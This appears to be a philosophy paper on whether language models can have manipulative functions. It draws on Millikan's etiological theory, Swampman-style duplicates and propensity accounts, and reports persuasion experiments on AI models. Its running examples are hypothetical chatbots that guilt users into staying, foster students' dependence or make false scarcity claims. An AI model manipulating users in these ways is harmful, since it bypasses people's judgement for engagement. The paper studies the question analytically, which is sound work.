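How well a model learns a phrase depends on how often the phrase occurs in its training text. Suppose two closing lines appear equally often in a collection of sales letters. Sellers repeated "Only three left" because it made customers hurry, whereas a faulty mailing program sent out the other line thousands of times and nobody answered. The model learns both lines equally well, so nobody could tell from its replies which one had worked on customers.

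### What people copy from one another

Millikan's theory covers words and customs as well as organs, so a phrase can have a function that nobody has in mind. In *On the rumored takeover by the genes and the Memes* (Millikan, 2021), she describes memes as things that spread because people copy them, such as tunes, proverbs and fashions. A sales technique can spread in the same way.

Millikan (2021) explains in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* that someone follows a convention only if she models her act on earlier ones, so that if they had been different, hers would have been too. If Susan wears black to a funeral only because her other coat is at the cleaner's, she is not following the custom. A raised hand can be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it copies. People can also copy indirectly, when someone trains them, or without noticing, as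 when they learn how far apart to stand in conversation.

The imitator's goodbyes seem to pass this test. If writers had usually ended conversations some other way, the model would have learned that way instead. Its exact words may be new, but Millikan (1995) notes in *Pushme pullyu Representations* that speakers usually reproduce words and grammatical patterns, not whole sentences. A reproachful goodbye could likewise follow an old pattern, such as mentioning the other person's departure and then one's own disappointment.

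*The Language - Thought Partnership* (Millikan, 2014) defines the stabilizing function of a form of words as the effect that keeps it in use by encouraging speakers to keep using it and hearers to keep responding to it in the same way. Imperatives, for example, have the function of getting hearers to comply, even if they usually fail. Millikan mentions a child who keeps teasing for things because adults occasionally give in. Guilt-inducing goodbyes may persist for the same reason.

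But a stabilizing function has to suit both speakers and hearers often enough that speakers keep using the phrase and hearers keep responding to it, so it is hard to see how manipulation could be one. Customers respond to "Only three left" because it is sometimes true and they are glad to know. A seller who says it with a full warehouse exploits that response. On Millikan's account, the phrase still has the function of informing people, and the seller is misusing it. If the model inherited only this function, its false claims of scarcity would be malfunctions.

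*Conventions and belief-desire psychology* objects that Millikan underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge. A defender of the transfer can avoid this dispute, because Millikan's general definition of a proper function doesn't require that everyone affected benefit. An anglerfish's lure, for example, has the function of attracting small fish, which the anglerfish then eats. Sellers may likewise copy false scarcity claims from one another because the claims hurry customers. Their practice then has the function of hurrying customers, even though the words have the function of informing them. The model inherits the practice's function only if it reproduces the practice as well as the words.

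### From the writers to the model

Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to language models to argue that the words they produce have meanings. An ant whose track in the sand happens to spell out a sentence has not used the sentence, because the functions of the words do not help explain the track. Grindrod thinks those functions do help explain what a language model writes. A word's function affects where people use it, and training makes the model sensitive to those patterns of use, which then shape its writing. The argument probably doesn't extend to a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, because such a program learns too little about why people use words.

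Grindrod admits that functions help explain a model's words in an unusual way, through statistical analysis of an enormous history of use. His argument concerns meaning, but one can extend it to persuasion. Sellers write "Only three left" where haste helps a sale, and the model learns to write it in similar places. The line's tendency to hurry people partly explains why sellers write it, and their use of it explains why the model does.

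The extension works only to the extent that writers kept using a form because of its effect. Novelists write guilt-inducing goodbyes to make a character believable, and critics of advertising quote slogans to condemn them. The imitator learns from these texts too, so its habit has mixed sources. The explanation condition can be met despite a good deal of mixture, because it requires only a partial explanation. But someone would have to show that writers who used guilt successfully contributed more than a trace to the habit.

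### Selected for prediction

Someone who accepts all this about human writers could still deny that the model's habit has a persuasive function. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) reports that some researchers argue that a language model's proper function is to fill in missing words, and that it therefore cannot understand them. Søgaard rejects the conclusion. A model is too small to memorise all its training text, so it must guess missing words some other way, and he thinks guessing well requires a grasp of meaning.

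His reply suggests how a model might learn to persuade. Knowing how campaign speeches influence an audience helps a model predict the next line of one. Training would preserve this skill because it improves predictions, and its effect on an audience would be a by-product, like the exclamation marks that became common along with flattery.

Grindrod himself doubts that prediction alone gives a model functions that concern the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would probably still learn to continue the text convincingly. A similar argument applies to persuasion. If copywriters had written the same advertisements for a museum but no customer had ever read them, the training would have gone exactly as it did.

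A defender can answer that copywriters would not have written the same advertisements if customers had always ignored them. Both sides are right about what would have happened, because the objector imagines the same text having no effect on readers, while the defender assumes the text would change too. The objector's comparison shows that the model's training did not itself select for persuasion, but the defender's shows that readers' reactions help explain why the model had a persuasive habit to learn.

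Which comparison matters depends on the theory of function. If a model's habit can get a function only from selection during the model's own training, the objector is right. Millikan's condition on reproductions favours the defender, as it did for the student distilled from a manipulative teacher. But the evidence is much worse here than in the student's case, because a company could examine one teacher's training records, while nobody has records of what worked for millions of writers.

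The habit may also have more than one function. Millikan says that a sentence can have both the function its speaker intends and the stabilizing function of its words, and that the two can conflict. Similarly, the imitator's goodbye could get the function of continuing a text as people would from the training procedure, and the function of keeping someone in conversation from earlier goodbyes.

### A jingle and two parrots

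Even if the persuasive function belongs to a form of words, something that repeats the words may not be a manipulator. Pepp and her co-authors use the example of an advertising jingle. Suppose an agency tries ten tunes on shoppers and keeps the one that sells the most soap without giving anyone a reason to buy it. The tune is on the radio partly because of that effect, so it meets the explanation condition. One might call the jingle manipulative, as people sometimes call a film manipulative, and say the soap company manipulates shoppers by playing it.

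A child then sings the jingle in the kitchen because she likes it, and her father buys the soap. She only heard the tune because it sold soap, so its effect on shoppers partly explains her singing too. Yet few people would call her a manipulator. Pepp and her co-authors can reply that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, but the influence on her father may be just as objectionable as the influence on the radio's listeners. If the child doesn't manipulate him, then influencing someone with an inherited persuasive form is not enough for manipulation.

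Unlike the child, the imitator makes its guilt-inducing remarks when someone is about to leave, which is when they can influence the person's decision. Imagine two parrots in a pet shop that have learned "You'll regret leaving without one" from the shopkeeper. Jack says it at all hours, often to an empty room. Polly says it only when a customer turns towards the door. Nobody has ever rewarded either bird for a sale. Both birds copied the shopkeeper's words, but Polly also copied his timing, and he says it at that moment because it sells pets.

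The imitator resembles Polly. It has learned when people try to make one another feel guilty, which is some evidence that it has copied the practice and not only the words. But it may not have learned when guilt works. Suppose parents often use guilt on teenagers, who usually leave anyway, while hardly anyone uses it on new acquaintances, who would usually stay. The imitator would copy the parents and use guilt on teenagers, whereas a model that chose its replies by their predicted effect would use it on new acquaintances. Researchers could use such mismatches to tell an inherited habit from a prediction about the user.

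If Polly is not a manipulator, it is hard to see why the imitator would be one, unless something other than its history makes it one. In the parrot's case, the shopkeeper is a better candidate for the manipulator than Polly is. The imitator has no single counterpart to the shopkeeper, and most of the people who wrote its training text never tried to influence its users.

### Persuasion with and without training for it

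*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on examples of persuasion made them more likely to persuade without being asked. Examples about harmless topics were enough to increase this tendency on controversial and harmful ones. Steering the models towards a trait did not reliably increase it. Fine-tuning on examples rewards a model for matching text, so it is the same kind of training the imitator received, but on a much smaller and more persuasive collection.

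Unrequested persuasion also seems common in ordinary use. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) audited five language models and found persuasive strategies in virtually all of their everyday conversations. Most were appeals to logic or numbers, with more appeals to emotion when the subject was mental health. The audit did not examine where the models had learned these strategies.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 models changed people's opinions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers calculated the difference in final ratings between participants who had a persuasive conversation and those who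 did not.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than telling them only to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making Meta's Llama models more persuasive. They fine-tuned some on 9,270 especially persuasive conversations. For others, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table shows the results in percentage points, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently after the initial prediction stage.

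| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Choosing Llama's replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama in this test from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average. The reward model only chose among replies, so it didn't change the weights of the model that wrote them. Each reply was chosen for its predicted effect on the participant, so it meets the explanation condition at the level of the reply if that effect is of the objectionable kind. Fine-tuning instead gave the model a history of copying what had worked, but had little measurable benefit.

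81% of the models' claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, apparently because it made more claims. Falsehood itself did not seem to help persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

More recent models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and messages of about 50 words, the models only tied with debaters who had practised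 against the AI. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable.

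None of these experiments tested a pure imitator. Even the Llama models without training for persuasion had been fine-tuned on general conversations, and the researchers had told every model to persuade. That instruction gave the replies a human purpose, regardless of what the models' training had selected. The results show that a model can persuade people without special training for it, but not that it would try to without being told.

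The experiments also measured persuasion, which does not by itself amount to manipulation. A participant who changes her mind after learning a relevant fact may have reasoned well. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A ten-point shift on a scale cannot show that the influence was covert or that it exploited such a weakness. Some of the 2026 results are worrying, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and that participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lies when more of what they read was false.

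On Klenk's view, even the true claims might be suspect. The researchers told the models to provide information because earlier work had found that doing so persuaded people best. Similarly, the politician in Gorin's example gives sound arguments because they win votes.

### Equal effects, different histories

The fine-tuned Llama models and the ones without persuasion training are close to a real example of models with different histories but equal effects. Their measured persuasiveness differed by only 0.26 points, though they did not behave identically, since the fine-tuned models made more accurate claims.

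An etiological theorist who looks only at a model's own training can assign a persuasive function to the fine-tuned models' habits, but not to the general models' habits, if copying conversations that people had responded to counts as selection. On Millikan's theory, both models' habits can have this function, because the general models may have inherited their habits from human writers, but the evidence is far better for the fine-tuned models. The explanation condition gives much the same result if the effect on readers can explain a habit through a chain of copying. On a propensity theory, both models' habits have the function if persuading people helps keep the models in service in the same surroundings. The theories disagree in the same way about the imitator and the reaction-trained chatbot.

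Søgaard considers it absurd that identical models could differ because of their histories. He is arguing against the view that words refer to things only in models trained on human feedback. A model that was already as good as it could be might go through that training without changing. On this view, its words would then refer to things, while the words of an identical copy saved before the training would not.

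The same could happen with persuasion. Suppose a company trains the imitator on users' reactions, and its guilt-inducing habit already keeps people talking so well that the training changes nothing. An etiological theorist can say the habit now has the function of keeping people talking, because the training would have removed it if users had left. Similarly, when a parliament reviews an old law and renews it word for word because it works, the law is then in force partly because of what it did. A copy of the imitator saved before the training lacks this history, but a propensity theorist would give its habit the same function as long as it served the same users.

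## An accidental duplicate with no history

A copy of the imitator saved before it trained on users' reactions still has a history, because people wrote the text it learned from. To remove history altogether, philosophers imagine a perfect duplicate that forms by chance. The best known is Swampman, from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987).

In Davidson's story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson denies that the replica recognises his friends, because it has never met them. He also denies that it means anything by the sound "house", because it did not learn the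 word in a setting that would give it a meaning. He does not see how it can have any thoughts.

Davidson used the story in an essay on self-knowledge. Hilary Putnam had argued that two people in the same physical state can mean different things by "water" if they learned the word from different liquids. Some philosophers concluded that people may not know what they believe, because their beliefs depend partly on things outside their heads. Davidson agreed that thoughts depend partly on causal relations to outside things, and he used Swampman to illustrate this, but he argued that people still know their own minds. He added in a footnote that an accidental creature could come to think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history with the things around him.

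Millikan had published a similar story in 1984. Davidson was mainly interested in what his replica had not learned, while Millikan was mainly interested in her double's lack of evolutionary ancestors. In her 1989 defence of proper functions, she imagines that scattered molecules converge by accident to form your double, sitting beside you. Its apparent heart pumps blood as yours does. But it does not reproduce any earlier heart, and nothing with a function produced it, so it meets neither of her conditions and pumping is not its proper function. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function either.

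In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan adds that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. If his brain made good soup for cannibals, making soup would be as much its function as thinking. A case in Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) makes this easier to accept. A man is having a heart attack when his double appears, and both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with the man's heart, but Lalor sees no grounds for saying what the double's organ is supposed to do.

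### Random numbers that match a trained model

Engineers usually fill a new model with random numbers before they train it. Suppose every number happens to match the reaction-trained chatbot's weights, and an engineer puts the model on a server without training it. When a user says goodbye, the model makes the same guilt-inducing remark as the original, although nobody's reactions or writing helped to produce it.

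Seven billion weights of 16 bits each make a string of 112 billion bits. If each bit is like the toss of a fair coin, the chance that they all match the original model's is about 10 to the power of minus 34 billion. A trillion computers each trying a trillion files a second since the Big Bang would have reduced the 34 billion in the exponent by only about 42. The habit probably doesn't require an exact match, but even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, the exponent would still be about minus 34 million.

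Millikan mentions that biologists also laugh at Swampman because the ingredients of a large molecule such as haemoglobin won't stick if they are just thrown together. But a disk can store any string of bits as easily as any other, so the random file is possible, though extremely unlikely.

An engineer who found such a match should conclude that someone had copied the file. Even if she had put the odds of a secret copy at one in a trillion, a coincidence would be far less likely. Millikan makes the same point about purposes in general. Nothing nearly as complex and well adapted as a person has ever existed without the right kind of history, so in practice we can safely infer a thing's history from its present abilities.

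The random file has slightly more history than Swampman. Engineers built the random number generator to produce unpredictable numbers, so by Millikan's second condition the file may have the derived function of being unpredictable. But the generator would have worked equally well if it had produced different numbers, so the generator does not give the file the function of keeping users in conversation.

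### Does identical treatment settle the matter?

A user who stays up late because of the duplicate's remark loses as much sleep as one who stays up because of the original's. The transcripts match word for word, and no test could tell the two running models apart. It seems to follow that if the original manipulates people, so does the duplicate, and that history cannot matter.

Identical things can still differ in ways that people care about. For example, one of two identical watches may be stolen, and only its past makes it so. A critic can reply that theft concerns ownership, which depends on the past, whereas manipulation is something a chatbot does now. But the explanation condition concerns why the chatbot behaves as it does, and a full answer can include past events.

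People have different intuitions about imaginary duplicates. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Fred Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. Dretske expects people to agree that the duplicate's fuel gauge does not have the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. Boorse, whom Lalor quotes, thinks people would go on attributing functions to lions' organs even if they discovered that the first lions had sprung into existence by chance. An etiological theorist can agree with him about today's lions, which exist partly because earlier lions' hearts pumped blood. On that theory, only the first lions' hearts would have lacked functions.

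### Fool's gold and swampcows

Millikan thinks the double's heart has no purpose, though she admits that many people would attribute one to it. She compares them to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. The double has the marks by which we recognise purposes, but those marks don't constitute a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red isn't what makes a liquid acidic. She also thinks fictional counterexamples can't test her definition, because it is a theoretical one.

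But a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold because they are different substances, and nobody could find such a difference between the double's heart and yours. The comparison works only if the basis of a purpose can lie entirely in the past, which the critic disputes.

Biological species are a better comparison. Karen Neander, in a paper that Millikan discusses, argues that philosophers should not revise biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from the human species. A swampcow, a chance duplicate of a cow, would not be a cow either, even if it gave milk, because cows have to be born of cows. Species is a respectable scientific category that depends on history, and it would be odd to reject it because of swampcows.

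Millikan accepts this but asks whether it matters, since the dispute may be only about words. William James once described campers arguing over whether a man who circles a tree has gone round a squirrel that always keeps its belly towards him. The answer depends only on what "round" means. Millikan thinks species are different because people can learn about a whole species from a sample. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit their genes from common ancestors and selection keeps them similar. What the student learns about humans does not extend to Swampman in the same way. She can infer that he has a salivation reflex, but only because he is a duplicate of Davidson, who is human.

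The same is true of models. An auditor who has studied several chatbots trained on users' approval has some reason to expect the next one to flatter people, but no reason to expect anything in particular from a file of random numbers. If she discovers which model the file matches, she can predict all its replies, but then she is relying on the match and not on anything chatbots have in common. So classifying models by their history helps to predict how untested ones will behave. This does not show that history decides which of two thoroughly tested models is manipulative.

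### Are there any real duplicates?

David Papineau has a simpler reason for ignoring Swampman. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) quotes his view that imaginary Swampmen matter no more to theories of mental content than imaginary molecules matter to chemistry. Real Swampmen would matter, but Papineau thinks a theory could survive a few awkward real cases, though not many, if dismissing them made it simpler or more unified. By this standard, a random file with a chance of 10 to the power of minus 34 billion doesn't threaten a theory of content.

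Peters replies that evolution has produced many real creatures like Swampman. At some point, a mutation gave an animal the first inner state that reliably responded to something in its surroundings, such as a predator, and made the animal behave in a way that helped it survive. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved the same way. On the etiological theory, the state has a function in the offspring because it helped their parent survive, but it had none in the parent. Every kind of mental representation must have had a first bearer like this, so there have been many such animals. Peters adds that the argument extends to any biological function.

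Defenders of etiological theories can no longer say that all the awkward cases are fictional, but the result is much easier to accept for functions than for minds. Peters presses it hardest against theories on which consciousness depends on functions. If the first mutant was not conscious but behaved exactly like its conscious offspring, consciousness seems to make no difference to behaviour. The function of a heart raises no similar problem, because nobody thinks that having a function makes the heart pump harder. The first light-sensitive patch of skin was a lucky accident that helped its bearer, and later animals have such patches because it helped. Both claims can be true even if the first patch had no function.

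Bigelow and Pargetter would disagree, as they did about the first animal that sweated. In *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, Mitchell (1995) defends an etiological theory against the problem of doubles and argues that their account does not address the explanatory problem that philosophers developed such theories to solve. Her criticism applies well to the random file, because even if its habit has a propensity function from the first minute, only chance explains how the habit got there.

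A propensity theorist also has to say what the duplicate's normal surroundings are. Millikan shows why this is difficult with a mouse called Amos. If normal surroundings are the average surroundings of mice, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would change Amos's dispositions under normal conditions, leaving mainly a disposition to explode. She concludes that we have to consider where mice have lived in the past. But the random file has no past surroundings. If its normal surroundings are the original's customers, they come from the original's history. If they are wherever the file now runs, its habit has no function until someone puts it on a server, and two identical files can differ in function because one company's customers react to guilt and another's do not. This is consistent with Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, but it means that even they cannot determine a model's functions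 from its weights alone.

### How soon could the duplicate acquire a function?

Lalor accepts that functions depend on causal history but thinks Swampman could acquire a function almost immediately. Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears. He waves at it, follows it with his eyes and mutters about it. Each movement changes what he sees, and this feedback helps to sustain the brain activity that controls the next movement. According to Lalor, that activity now persists because of its effects, and Swampman's inner states are about the fly. Someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt has likewise learned to ride, but almost instantly. By Lalor's account, Neander would allow Swampman only "replica-learning", because Swampman lacks the evolutionary history that real learning needs.

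A brain changes as it is used, but companies normally don't change a model's weights while it is in service. If a user stays because of the duplicate's guilt-inducing remark, nothing in the file changes, and the file would have stayed on the disk even if the remark had failed. So the habit would not acquire a function the way Swampman's does. It might acquire one if the company trained the duplicate on users' reactions, or kept it running because so many people used it. Feedback can also work within a single conversation, since the model reads the user's latest message before it replies.

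### When the question is about manipulation

Philosophers invented these duplicates to test theories of thought and meaning. The claim that a file of random numbers does not manipulate anyone is less startling than the claim that Swampman has no thoughts when he greets his friends and complains about flies. Someone who denies that the file manipulates anyone can still hold that its remarks harm people and that the company should switch it off.

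A theorist of manipulation, however, can't dismiss imaginary cases as readily as Millikan does. Pepp and her co-authors use invented cases themselves, including the Instagram engineer and Daniel's dinner. If they are improving the concept of manipulation for practical use, they can reasonably say that it only needs to work in situations people will actually meet. But if invented cases can support the explanation condition, they can also count against it. It would be more consistent to accept that the duplicate's habit is harmful but not manipulative, as the condition implies.

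Manipulation doesn't require meaningful sentences. In Klenk's roach motel, customers stay because the website makes it hard to cancel, whatever is written on its pages. If Davidson's conclusion about meaning applies to the duplicate, its sentences mean nothing and it has not reproached anyone. Its users only read a reproach into them, as the walker saw a crack in a streak of mud. But a meaningless remark that makes people feel guilty could still be manipulative if it occurs for the right reason.

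### A new reply from an accidental model

Suppose the original chooses its replies by their predicted effect, scoring each draft by how likely it is to keep this particular user in the conversation. The accidental duplicate calculates the same scores. It has this habit purely by chance, so the habit fails the explanation condition. But each reply has a further explanation, because the duplicate chose it for scoring higher than the alternatives.

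This may not be enough. The original gives a guilt-inducing remark a high score because guilt worked on earlier users, while the duplicate does so because of the random numbers. The duplicate would score the remark just as highly if guilt drove everyone away, so its score is right only by luck. If it makes such a remark to someone it knows nothing about, guilt's tendency to keep people from leaving does not explain the remark.

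The situation changes once the user has written something that affects the scores. Suppose Maya mentions that she hates letting people down. This raises the duplicate's score for a guilt-inducing remark from 0.4 to 0.8, above the 0.5 for a joke, so the duplicate sends the remark. If Maya tended to leave when people tried to make her feel guilty, and had said so, the remark's score would have fallen to 0.1 and she would have received the joke. The duplicate's choice now depends, through her message, on how Maya tends to react. Guilt's tendency to influence her therefore helps to explain why she received the remark. If guilt influences her by bypassing her judgement, the remark meets the explanation condition, even if the duplicate has existed for only a minute.

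An enormous coincidence explains why the duplicate exists, but not why it responds to Maya's message in this way. Similarly, if lightning happened to assemble a thermostat, the thermostat would still turn on the heating because the room was cold.

Someone who follows Millikan might also object that the duplicate cannot predict anything, because its inner states are not about Maya or anyone else. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* suggests an answer. Swampman's brain contains a structure that happens to match the layout of Davidson's house. The match explains why he finds the right door, even though the structure was never supposed to represent the house. We can say he expects a door there, but only as a convenient way of speaking. In the same sense, the duplicate's scores can match how people react and guide its choice. Under the explanation condition, a tendency to influence people must explain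 the reply, but the model need not have genuine thoughts about that tendency.

Suppose a simpler chatbot answers every goodbye with the same remark. An accidental duplicate of it would not meet the condition at either level, because the duplicate has this habit by chance and makes the remark out of habit.

### A habit that appears by chance in training

The random duplicate will never occur in practice, but chance also affects ordinary models. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, so two runs with the same data and reward can produce models with different tendencies.

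Suppose a company trains a homework chatbot ten times and rewards it only for correct answers. One of the ten models develops a habit of ending its answers with "Check with me before you decide anything else." The company releases this model in March because it is slightly better at maths than the others. Students begin to ask it about their friends, their clothes and what to have for lunch, and gradually stop trusting their own judgement.

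The closing remark is more likely an accident than a by-product of learning to answer homework questions, because only one of the ten models makes it. If it were a by-product, as the exclamation marks were of learning to flatter, most of the models would probably make it. In March the remark resembles the useful new state in Peters's first mutant, because its effect suits the company but does not explain why the remark is there.

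In May, a developer notices that students keep coming back and traces this to the closing remark. In June, she could release a new version that is equally good at homework but does not make the remark. She keeps the old version because students depend on it. From then on, the habit persists partly because it fosters dependence, so its relevant history begins in June. If the remark fosters dependence by bypassing students' judgement, it also meets the explanation condition from that point. The same would be true of the mud if a shopkeeper left it on the pavement because it made walkers swerve towards his window.

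On Garson's theory, the remark could get its function without the company retraining or copying the model, because retention can be enough. Millikan's rough definition implies a short delay, because it requires a reproduction, and the same model is still running right after the decision. The remark would get its function when the company first copies the model because of the decision, perhaps when it adds a server that evening.

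If the developer had noticed the effect but left the remark in place only because removing it would take a week, the students' dependence would not explain why it stayed. Her reason for keeping the remark matters, and a company could easily misdescribe it. For example, she might write in her notes that students find the chatbot "supportive". If she judged this by how often they returned, and they returned because they no longer trusted themselves, their dependence still helps to explain her decision.

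The habit's history could also begin before anyone notices it. Suppose the company closed its least popular products in April, and the homework chatbot survived only because dependent students used it so much. Their dependence would then explain why the remark was still in use, although nobody at the company knew about it. This is enough to give the remark a function on Buller's weaker etiological theory, but not on a theory that requires competition, because in April the company chose among different products, not between versions of the chatbot with and without the remark. The choice in June was between two such versions, so it satisfies both kinds of theory.

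Once the company has kept the remark for its effect, the remark's accidental origin no longer counts against its having a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that recent selection determines a trait's function. On this view, a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' forelimbs were. By the same reasoning, what happened in June can give the remark a function it did not have in March.

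A propensity theorist could date the function to March, if the students' dependence already made the company likely to keep the model. On the etiological theories, the remark had no such function in March because nothing had yet kept it for its effect, and the decision in June cannot change why students received it earlier. Students who read it in March and in July may have become equally dependent on the chatbot, but only the July remark was there partly because it makes students dependent.

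## A model trained to manipulate that no longer does

The opposite of an accidental duplicate is a habit that has all the history an etiological theory requires but no longer works. Suppose that two years after its release, the reaction-trained chatbot no longer keeps anyone from leaving.

This could have happened in several ways. The chatbot may still make the guilt-inducing remark, but users may have learned to see through it and ignore it. The company may have trained the model further for honesty, so that it now answers goodbyes with "Good night". Or the honesty training may have left a chatbot that makes the remark only under rare conditions, such as when a user says goodbye in Latin.

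### Things that cannot do what they are for

A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it has the function of doing, so it must keep that function while it fails. The main argument for etiological theories is that they allow for this, because they hold that a thing's history fixes its function. On these theories, a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. If a function were just a present disposition, the heart would have lost that function, and nothing would be wrong with it.

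Millikan adds that broken things are still full members of their categories. A can opener that opens no cans is defective but still a can opener, whereas a monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being defective. The typical member doesn't have to succeed either. Most mating displays may attract no mate, but they are still mating displays.

Millikan also objects that tendencies come in degrees. If the guilt-inducing remark once kept 30 users in 100 from leaving and now keeps only two, a theory based on tendencies has to set some number below which the remark loses its function, and she thinks any such number would be arbitrary. On her theory, the remark still has the function of keeping users in conversation, even though they now ignore it. They ignore it because they have changed, not because anything in the model is broken.

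Millikan argues that broken things keep their functions, but her argument does not cover missing things. If the honesty training really removed the retrained chatbot's habit of making guilt-inducing remarks, there are no such remarks left to fail at their function. Similarly, a patient no longer has a defective heart after surgeons remove it. The retrained chatbot can have the old function only if something remains to have it, such as a habit that the training suppressed without removing.

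### How a propensity theorist can reply

Bigelow and Pargetter accept that a trait loses its function when it no longer helps its bearer in its natural habitat. They would rather say that the trait had the function, and they see no pressing need to insist that it still does. This view fits manipulation fairly well, since few people would want to say that a chatbot that now wishes everyone good night has the function of making them feel guilty.

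This view is harder to apply to diseased hearts, but a propensity theorist can appeal to normal surroundings. Bigelow and Pargetter say that a sound heart still performs its function in a body whose other organs have failed, even though it does nothing to prolong life there, because it would prolong life if the other organs were healthy. They also say that when an environment changes suddenly, "natural habitat" still refers to the old one for a while. The ignored remark would therefore keep its function for some time after users saw through it, and then lose that function at no definite date.

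This doesn't help with a heart whose own muscle has failed, since healthy surroundings would not make it pump. A propensity theorist can distinguish capacities by the conditions they require. A failing heart may be unable to pump well unaided but able to with medicine, so it lacks one capacity to pump and has another. But enough retraining could make almost any model induce guilt. Unless the theorist limits the help to something modest, such as a different system prompt, almost every polite chatbot will count as a defective manipulator.

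Another reply is that a heart that does not pump fails by the standard of its kind, because hearts generally do pump. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, repeats Neander's objection that if every heart failed at once, hearts would no longer generally pump, so none would count as diseased. Boorse, who defines a trait's function by its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, answered that what is typical has to be judged over a long period that includes the past. Garson concludes that Boorse's theory is historical after all.

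A single update can cause such a general failure in chatbots, whereas in hearts it would take a catastrophe. If the company replaces the weights on all its servers, no running instance induces guilt anymore. Anyone who says that these instances fail by the standard of their kind must be counting last year's versions as part of that kind.

Garson thinks that what counts as a natural habitat also depends on history. Bigelow and Pargetter allow a delay between a change in an animal's surroundings and a change in its natural habitat, so if the Arctic ice melts, a polar bear's natural habitat remains icy for a time. Garson suspects that this is true only because polar bears recently survived and thrived on the ice.

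Bertrand (2011), in *Proper environment and the SEP account of biological function*, raises a different objection, which is that Bigelow and Pargetter's account is circular. They describe an organ's natural habitat as a functioning, healthy body, which defines function in terms of function. Using a creature's current surroundings instead would avoid the circle, but functions would then change far too quickly. For example, a migrating goose's functions would change at every stop. And if a miner were trapped with little air, an abnormally slow heart might keep her alive, but Bertrand would still say that the heart was malfunctioning and helped her only by luck.

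In Bertrand's own proposal, the relevant surroundings are those in which a population has lasted, or will last, long enough for a useless trait to degenerate. Whether a trait has a function today may therefore depend on what happens later. Bertrand regards this as a propensity theory because the trait must still tend to enhance survival in those surroundings, which a vestigial trait does not. If he is right, a propensity theorist can use history to identify the surroundings without making past success the source of the function. The theory would still disagree with Millikan's about the ignored remark once the wary users had been around long enough.

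### Can selected functions malfunction?

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, argues that etiological theories explain malfunction no better than their rivals do. Selection favoured only hearts that pumped, so if past success defines the category, only hearts with the property that succeeded belong to it. A heart that never had that property, or has lost it through disease, then falls outside the category. It cannot fail at pumping, because pumping either never was its function or no longer is.

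The argument applies equally to remarks. Users' reactions favoured goodbyes that held people, and a goodbye that holds nobody is not one of those.

An etiological theorist can answer the part about loss fairly easily. A history of selection may require a thing to have had the successful property, but not to keep it. A heart that fails at sixty once pumped well, just as the remark that is now ignored once worked.

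Things that are defective from the start are harder to account for. A baby may be born with a hole in its heart, and a distilled student may learn its teacher's remark so clumsily that it never gets a user to stay. A theory can include both by requiring only that a thing descend from successful items by nearly the same process that produced those items and share enough of their underlying structure. A heart with a hole in it meets this requirement, but a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest does not. The word "nearly" is vague, but the boundary between a malformed heart and a lump is vague too.

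This answer requires giving up the claim that ancestry alone can give a model a manipulative function. The clumsy student still has a recognisable version of the guilt-inducing habit, so its habit can malfunction. If the retrained chatbot has nothing left that resembles the habit, its descent from a manipulative model does not give it a manipulative function.

### When an old function lapses

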